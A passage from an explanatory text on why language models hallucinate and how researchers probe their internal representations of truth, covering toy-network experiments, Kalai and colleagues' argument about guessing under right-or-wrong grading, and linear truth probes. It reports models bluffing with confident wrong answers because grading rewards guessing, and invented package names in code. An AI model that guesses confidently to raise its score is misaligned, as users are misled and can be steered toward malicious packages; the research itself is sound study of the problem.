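2. If T is 1, it gives both subjects their correct attributes.
3. If T is 0, it picks both attributes at random from the full list.

When T is 1, an example might be "capital-of-France, Paris, Churchill's-nationality, British". When T is 0, it might be "capital-of-France, Norwegian, Churchill's-nationality, Lima". The model receives only the tokens, not the value of T.

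Suppose the model has memorized every correct attribute and half of the examples are true. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction for Churchill's nationality gives "British" a probability of about one half and spreads the rest over the other attributes. If it uses the first pair and sees "Paris", it can infer that T is almost certainly 1, so "British" is nearly certain to follow. If it sees "Norwegian", it can infer that T is 0, so "British" is no more likely than any other attribute.

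The gain is easy to calculate. The training penalty for a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits. Let A be the number of attributes. A model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each of the others β = (1 − ρ)/A, so its average penalty is

−α log₂ α − (A − 1) β log₂ β

A model that knows T pays nothing when T is 1 and log₂ A when T is 0, which averages (1 − ρ) log₂ A. As A grows, the difference between the two penalties approaches

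H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, a measure of how uncertain T is before the model has seen anything. With 512 attributes, the penalties in bits are:

| Share of true examples, ρ | Ignoring T | Knowing T | Saving | H(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 4.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The more truthful the training text, the less a model gains by representing the difference between true and false statements. If 99% of examples are true, a model that predicts every example will be true is wrong only 1% of the time.

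### How the network marks a falsehood

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a simplified network with a single layer. It compares the attribute it has stored for a subject with the attribute in the text:

1. The subject adds its stored attribute to the network's activations.
2. The attribute in the text subtracts itself.
3. If the two match, they largely cancel out. If they don't, both leave something behind.
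4. A normalization step, which is standard in language models, rescales the activations to a fixed length.

A miniature version shows why the last step matters. Suppose the activations are just two numbers. The first is always 3, and the second is what the comparison leaves behind, which is 0 for a match and either 4 or −4 for a mismatch, depending on the words:

| First pair | Before normalization | Length | After normalization |
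|---|---|---|---|
| Match | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| One mismatch | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Another mismatch | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.6, −0.8) |

Before normalization, the match lies exactly between the two mismatches, so no straight line can put it on one side and both mismatches on the other. After normalization, the first number alone separates them, because it is 1 for the match and 0.6 for the mismatches. A simple probe could then find a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their simplified network, too, a linear probe on the first attribute can succeed only if the network normalizes its activations.

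The rescaling also affects the next prediction. After a match, the activations are small, so normalization enlarges them, including the part that favours the correct second attribute. This raises the probability the network assigns to the attribute it memorized, while a mismatch lowers it.

### Memorizing first, separating later

The researchers then trained a version in which every part of the network could change, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network memorized the correct attributes. It predicted them with near certainty even in false examples, where they were almost always wrong. The network had trained on about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, before a probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the network stopped predicting the correct attribute after a false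 first pair.

When 99.9% of the examples were true, the separation came later. When all of them were true, it never appeared, although it did appear in the simplified network. A model may therefore need some falsehoods in its training data to learn to represent truth.

The network uses this truth representation to match the document, which is what its training rewards. After a false first pair, the representation makes the correct attribute less likely to follow. It therefore steers the output toward the truth only where the document has been accurate so far.

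If the same holds for code, a program that already contains two invented calls could make a model more likely to write a third.

### From the toy network to language models

To test whether the effect depends on the artificial language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small but otherwise ordinary models on English sentences about simple facts, such as where someone works. They joined the sentences in pairs, each either entirely true or entirely false. The models again memorized the facts first and later separated true sentences from false ones.

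They also tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, by having it complete a sentence about which language someone speaks. It gave the correct answer about four and a half times as much probability after two true sentences of the same kind as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted its activations along the direction from false towards true, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show that Llama computes truth the way the toy network does.

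For Pythia-6.9B, the developers have released copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could follow its progress. They tested it on factual statements that came after either true or false ones:

| Training step | Correct word ranked first | Probe's score for true against false context (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
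| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two phases are much less distinct here, since the probe improves while the model is still memorizing. In Pythia, the signal builds up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization produces the separation. They present their mechanism as one way a truth representation can arise, and probably not the only one.

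### "True" means most frequent in training

In the toy language, the correct attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If the program had paired "capital-of-France" with "Rome" in 99% of examples, the network would have stored Rome and treated Paris as false, because nothing in the experiment connects the network to the real France.

The most frequent answer is usually the true one for well-known facts, but it can be wrong for code when a library changes. If a thousand tutorials use a function that the latest version has dropped, and ten use its replacement, a model of this kind would mark the old function as correct. This is a version of what Mácha calls the truth source problem. A model can use co-occurrence to sort statements without labels, but frequency determines which ones it treats as true.

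The falsehoods in the toy language are also random, which makes them easy to tell from the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares random errors with consistent ones. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one condition, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

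Krestnikov then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of that total. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters averaged 59.0% when the errors were random but 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either condition.

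Outdated code resembles the consistent condition. The old `print "hello"` follows the rules of Python 2 as reliably as the new form follows those of Python 3, so there is no reason to expect a model to treat it as noise. However, Krestnikov measured only what the models would write, and a model that gives both solutions equal probability could still represent which set of rules each belongs to. The models also favored the correct solution over one false rule of a different design, at 55.6%, so it isn't clear which consistent falsehoods models will write as readily as the truth.

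### Why a good predictor still writes falsehoods

The toy network can recognize a falsehood only by comparing it with a fact it has stored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model has no such fact, basic training leads it to write falsehoods even if every training document is true.

Their argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid answers, drawn from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors, drawn at random. One can use any language model to take this test. Let E be the number of possible errors for a question. The model accepts an answer if it gives the answer a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

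error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in the test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof considers the two mistakes a model can make in the test:

- *Accepting an error.* Each wrong answer to a question makes up 1/(2E) of the test items for that question. The model accepts it only if it would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is twice as much.
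- *Rejecting a valid answer.* Valid answers are half of the test, so the rejected ones are twice as common in the training text as in the test. If δ is small, the model gives answers below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in that text. Valid answers can take up at most V/E of this total, so the rest must go to errors.

Suppose the training text contains nothing about certain people's birthdays, and documents that mention a birthday always give a date. For each person, 364 dates are wrong. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so V is 2. The model can do no better than chance in the test, so its error rate there is 0.5. Its error rate when writing is therefore at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% if δ is close to zero.

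Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Answers that vary between attempts suggest guessing rather than a false belief.

The bound depends on δ being small, and basic training tends to make it small. If δ were large, the model would be giving too much or too little probability to the answers above the threshold. Rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction error, so training would push the model to do that. A model can avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", or by answering only from a fixed database, but it would predict ordinary text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for models that have had only basic training. Later training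 can make a model give up some prediction accuracy to avoid falsehoods.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model has read ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and three are about other people, each mentioned only once. Turing's method uses the share of statements about people mentioned only once, here 3 in 10, as an estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If many people have appeared only once, there are probably many more who haven't appeared at all.

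For arbitrary facts, where nothing but the training text could reveal the answer, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and s is the share of them that are the only one on their subject. With 100 million statements about birthdays, a fifth of them the only one about that person, this gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 0.9, and the formula gives no useful bound.

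The errors in this result come from questions about people who don't appear in the training text. The share of facts that appear there only once indicates how common those questions will be, but a model may have memorized the one-off facts themselves perfectly. The result assumes that users ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. If they ask more often about obscure subjects, the error rate will be higher.

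A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, where errors are avoidable.

### Patterns and arbitrary facts in code

Code combines the two more tightly than most text does, because a single name can follow a general convention and still depend on one person's choice:

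| Pattern a model can learn from many libraries | Arbitrary fact it must learn separately |
|---|---|
| Python's string methods have lower-case names | Strings have `startswith` but not `contains` |
| A method that adds an item has a short verb as its name | Lists use `append`, and sets use `add` |
| A package's name often resembles its import name | The package behind `cv2` is opencv-python |
| An install command consists of `pip install` and a name | Someone has registered that name on PyPI |

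Each pattern appears in thousands of documents, so a model can apply it to a library it has hardly seen. The fact in the right-hand column may appear in very few. A model that has learned the pattern but not the fact will write a name that has the right form but may not exist. This explains why invented names look so much like real ones, whether or not the model has a concept of truth. A programmer who had learned the same conventions would make similar guesses, as Tom did with `contains`.

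Training text also contains little information about what doesn't exist. It includes many import lines for real packages, but people rarely write that a package name is unregistered. If a name never appeared in a model's training text, the package may not exist, or it may just be obscure.

The birthday calculation doesn't carry over exactly to code. It assumes every possible answer is equally likely, but a package for reading YAML files will probably have "yaml" in its name. There may also be few plausible wrong names. If there are only ten, the term 2/E is 0.2, which cancels out a one-off share of 20% and leaves no bound.

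Kalai and colleagues also show that when a model must choose one of C options and only one is right, its error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times its error rate in the validity test, for a suitable threshold. With five candidate names and no information about them, the test error rate is 50% and the model is wrong at least 80% of the time. If knowing the conventions reduces the test error rate to 10%, the minimum drops to 16%. So knowing the conventions makes a model more reliable, even though it still doesn't know which name is correct.

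Together with the toy network, these results suggest that a truth representation should fail on packages missing from the training data. A model that detects falsehoods by comparing text with stored facts has nothing to compare the name of such a package with, and these are also the packages it has to guess about. It should do well on functions that many documents describe. A probe could therefore separate true from false statements very well in general and still miss many invented names.

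Missing facts don't explain every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the rule is harder for models to apply because they receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the answer right by spelling the word out first. The Android error may not come from a missing fact either, since the model may have read about both classes and confused them.

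### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of grading models work against this. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, where models try to fix problems in real software and are graded on whether the result passes its tests. Under such grading, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer.

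The effect shows up in rankings on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it has to be. The instructions would state a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

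p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For two levels of confidence, answering has these expected scores:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Answer 60% likely to be right | Answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Their paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence above two thirds.

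The argument about grading explains less than the argument about basic training, because a benchmark only measures a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can contribute only if developers train or select models to score well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading but lists other sources of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change those ratings.

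The proposal also requires a model to have a usable estimate of whether it is right. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated after basic training and less so after reinforcement learning.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students who bluff in exams, which recalls Frankfurt's student with the unread book. But right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward indifference to truth. To score well, a model has to give the answer most likely to be true, so this grading favours output that depends on what the model has learned. It doesn't reward showing how uncertain that answer is. Someone can have a perfectly good concept of truth and still guess when a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

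For code, automatic tests can serve as the training reward itself, so they encourage guessing more directly than a benchmark does. A program that calls an invented function crashes and scores 0, but a reply that declines to write the program also scores 0. If the model's best guess at a function name has a 30% chance of being right, writing it has an expected score of 0.3. An equally uncertain guess at a package name in an install command could lead a user to a malicious package, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 or higher would suit that case better.

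A model that is unsure of a date can also say "sometime in autumn". *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) aims to train models to give less specific answers when they know less, and warns that they may then be vague or silent more often about underrepresented people and places. An import line, however, must contain an exact name, so a model that is unsure of the name can express its doubt only in a comment or in the reply around the code.

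## Whether the internal signals are signals of truth

In real text, true statements tend to differ from false ones in style, topic and frequency. A probe that separates true statements from false ones in an ordinary language model may therefore be detecting one of these differences instead of truth. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their toy network on an invented language for this reason.

### How a linear probe works

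To build a probe, researchers run a model on statements that they have labelled true or false, and record its activations. They usually take those at the last token, because earlier tokens carry no information about the words that follow them. They then look for weights that predict the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

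p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is the list of weights that defines the truth direction. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the lists contain only two numbers, μ is (1, 3) and w is (2, −1):

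| Statement | h | h − μ | Total | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | (0.5, 4) | (−0.5, 1) | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |

The probe classifies the first statement as true and the second as false. In Llama-3.1-8B, which many of these studies use, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0, even though it separates the two groups completely.

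A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a pattern that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The information the probes find therefore comes from training, but the test doesn't show what that information is about.

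An accurate probe may also fail to reflect the model's own judgment of a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", on six subjects. They trained small neural networks as probes on five of the subjects. To see whether the probes had found something general, they tested them on the sixth, and the probes did well.

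Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their probe reads pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If it gives them the values p₊ and p₋, its training penalty is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss pushes the two values to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of only 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, the method was often over 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But it reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as today's chat models.

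Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. They averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements separately, then used the direction from one average to the other. According to Poulis and colleagues, these directions worked across subjects and sentence structures.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the first two methods on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negations. Depending on the layer, probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind classified 81 to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly but only 37 to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Guessing would get about 50%. The researchers then added the plain versions of the same scientific statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60%.

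The method without labels did no better. On plain statements and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, though its training penalty was close to zero. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average value of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the penalty without any information about truth.

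### A second direction

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that activations contain two signals related to truth. The general truth signal is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. The other signal also depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. It is positive for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and negative for the rest.

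A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the signals apart, because they always agree there. Suppose it simply adds them. Its result on negated statements then depends on which is stronger:

| Statement | Polarity signal twice as strong | Equal strength | General signal twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
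| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 |

If the polarity signal is stronger than the general one, the probe gets every negated statement backwards. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers separate the two signals and keep the general one.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the signals changes from layer to layer. They trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated ones. Scores on negated statements recovered in the middle layers, where one direction worked for both kinds of statement.

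At layer 7, the polarity signal accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general signal for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general signal was stronger. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-signal picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. A probe on an early layer can therefore appear to detect truth very well when it is detecting something else.

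Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the models' limited ability. They trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes beat chance, which is a low standard, on none of the subjects for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-trained version of the 70B model. A later layer might have given better results for the 8B model, because they probed it at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong. But the choice of layer can't explain all the failures, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Differences in ability between models plausibly explain some of them.

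*Social Priors* (2026) supports this with results from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Bürger's general direction, fitted to that model, scored 1.0 on affirmative and on negated statements. The same direction had a median score of 0.96 when applied to 15 further-trained versions of the model and 200 new statements. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of false statements passed as true, typically only half of the true ones passed.

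Researchers can record activations only in models whose weights they have, so nearly all of these studies use open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Results from Bao and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more consistent truth direction, but this trend comes from a single family of models with no more than 70 billion parameters.

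### When the truth has to be worked out

Whether Paris is in France is a matter of recall, but a model has to compute whether a sum is right. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on nine tasks that call for different amounts of computation:

| Task | Example | Separation of true from false |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
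| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Partial, and only in later layers |
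| Counting in two countries at once | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Partial, and only in later layers |
| One arithmetic step | 37 + 15 = 52 | Clear, but only in later layers |
| Two steps | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Weaker |
| Three steps | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Weaker still |

With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. When the list grew to three, the score fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only a little more, so counting itself seems to be the difficulty. A probe trained on two cities scored just 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model contained some information about whether the count was right, but not along the direction that worked for simple facts.

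Other directions carried over surprisingly well. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single sums averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of statement about recalled facts. Sums and statements about cities share almost no words, so a probe that had learned a peculiarity of arithmetic shouldn't transfer this well.

Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If a model can't compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), its activations won't encode whether a given answer is correct, so a probe can't detect it. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone might weaken the signal.

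The direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. Under such instructions, the probe trained on single sums improved to 1.0 on recalled facts. Putting meaningless words in front instead moved the direction less and didn't improve transfer. A probe trained on direct questions may therefore not work while a model is writing an import line.

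### Truth directions and what a small model knows

If a truth direction depends on stored facts, it should work less well where a model knows less. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Vicidomini, an independent researcher, studied this in 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. He used pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, he subtracted one statement's activations from the other's, then took the main direction of the differences across all pairs. He read the activations at the full stop ending each statement, so that the direction couldn't simply reflect which word came last.

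In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The negation problem therefore occurs in a very small model, and Bürger's solution works there too.

Vicidomini also compared his single direction with a full linear probe, which can use any combination of the activations:

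| Test statements | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixed from two collections | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed 32% of 200 prompts about the often obscure facts. Both methods did worse on these facts than on common ones. The large gap in the last row suggests that the best direction differs between kinds of material, and that no single direction works well for all of them.

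His figures don't support his further claim that, within each family of models, the gap between the two methods shrinks as the models know more. The claim holds for his two Llama-3.2 models. But in the two Granite models, the gap grew slightly from 0.144 to 0.150 as the share of facts they could complete rose from 26 to 34%, and the two Gemma models don't fit the claim either. In the Qwen, Llama-3.2 and Granite families, the full probe itself scored higher in models that completed more of the facts, a simpler pattern that fits the figures better. This agrees with the expectation that truth directions are least reliable for packages about which a model has learned little.

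Vicidomini also separately scored the two parts of each layer that contribute to the activations. At the layer where the signal was clearest, the attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens, did better than the other part in all 14 models. This agrees with Mendozza and Søgaard's results for single attention heads.

### Statements about things that do not exist

A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" names two invented places, so a model has no stored fact that supports or contradicts it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave such statements a third label, "neither". They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

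Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first adapted older probes to output "neither" when they could not confidently classify a statement as true or false. The probes still confidently classified many statements about invented things as one or the other. The researchers then combined three classifiers, trained separately to identify true, false and "neither" statements, and used every token as input instead of only the last. The combined probe performed much better and generalized better to other subjects. The models therefore contain information that separates invented names from real ones, but a probe trained only on true and false statements may miss it.

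Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. If they did, the directions for "true" and "false" should be opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1. The measured directions were far less opposed.

This result has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose activations contain just two numbers, the first for truth and the second for familiarity. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements about invented things at (0, −1), so true and false are exact opposites in the first number. Classifiers for "true" and "false" must both also reject statements about invented things. If each uses the direction from the average of the other two groups to its own, the directions are (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38 rather than −1, because both include familiarity. The finding may therefore show that models represent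 familiarity alongside truth, not that they treat truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They cut a statement off before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations along a direction. They compared the change in the probability of the right ending, "Latvia", with the change for a random ending of the same length. Averaged over models and subjects, the difference was 0.44 standard deviations for their own "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger's and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's. All three directions affected right endings in particular. But the averages leave out signs, so we can't tell from them whether a shift towards "true" made the right ending more likely.

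The third label is hard to apply to code. The statement that a registry lists an invented package is false, but a model that has not encountered the package's name has as little information about it as it has about Staakess.

### How invented things unsettle judgements

Fictional places are unreal too, but models have read about them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same subjects and 16 open models, and added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They asked how far the judgement of ordinary true statements changes if one treats statements about unreal things as true, and tested this in two ways:

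- *With probes*: they retrained a probe with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled true.
- *With prompts*: they put 100 of the invented or fictional statements before a question about whether an ordinary statement was correct.

The table gives the share of all ordinary true statements that the probe or model had first judged true and then no longer did:

| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
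|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Meanings of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Invented things changed more judgements in every case, but the two experiments measure different things. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so the first two columns concern how the model's activations are arranged. They indicate that it is hard to separate true and invented statements from false ones with a line. The researchers found that activations for invented things lay close to those for ordinary statements, both true and false, while those for fiction lay further away.

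Some of the difference between the probes may come from the amount of data. The collection has 1,752 statements about invented cities but only 700 about fictional ones, so relabelling the invented-city statements changed more of the training set. The prompts are a fairer comparison because they always contained 100 statements, and the difference there is smaller. Both kinds of prompt had a large effect. Of the true statements about cities that the models had first accepted, they no longer accepted 59% after prompts about invented places and 43% after prompts about fictional ones.

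A later study looks at how well a judgement holds up alongside the model's other judgements. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

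γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject, including those it treats as neither true nor false. Pr(P | x) is the model's degree of support for P given x, and t is the lowest degree of support for any statement that counts as one of its beliefs. If t is 0.4 and support for the Oslo claim stays above 0.4 given each of seven out of ten such statements, the claim's stability is 0.7. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

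The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Belief strength alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models' answers in conversation. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

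The conversations are a useful check because they show that readings from activations can predict behaviour the probe wasn't trained to predict. But they don't settle whether those readings concern truth, because a model that represented only what most people say could also be less likely to change some of its answers than others.

### Rival readings of a successful probe

True statements are usually also common, widely believed and plausible. Researchers can separate these properties from truth only with statements on which they come apart:

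| What the probe may be detecting | Test statements | What it should do if that is right |
|---|---|---|
| How often the training text makes the claim | Falsehoods that the training text repeats | Classify them as true |
| What most people say | Popular misconceptions | Classify them as true |
| How plausible the wording is | Likely and unlikely text that states no facts | Separate the likely from the unlikely |

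Logical consistency can't replace such tests. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, always adds up to 1. Burns's consistency penalty would therefore be as low for a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" as for one that detects truth.

Truth probes might detect how often something appears in the training text rather than whether it is true. Results on negation rule out the crudest version of this explanation, in which a probe detects only that words such as "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Such a probe would classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Early-layer probes made this kind of error, but middle-layer probes didn't. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested the explanation more directly by applying truth probes to models trained further on false facts. On multiple-choice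 questions, the probes tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true. However, they often did so for the original model too, so they may work badly in that format.

Even a clear result could mean either that a model holds a mistaken belief or that it has only recorded how often something appears in its training text. A person who has read only mistaken textbooks believes falsehoods, but her beliefs are still about what is true. To distinguish the two interpretations, researchers need cases in which a model has good reason to reject what its training text mostly says, such as a function that most tutorials use but the release notes list as removed.

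A truth direction might track common opinion instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested this with false statements that people in an earlier era believed. A probe could separate them from statements that were false for that era, but its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The models therefore seem to represent what people once believed separately from what is true. This is evidence against the common-opinion reading, but it isn't decisive, because a truth direction might still follow what most people say today. Testing that would require present-day misconceptions that a model can recognize as wrong.

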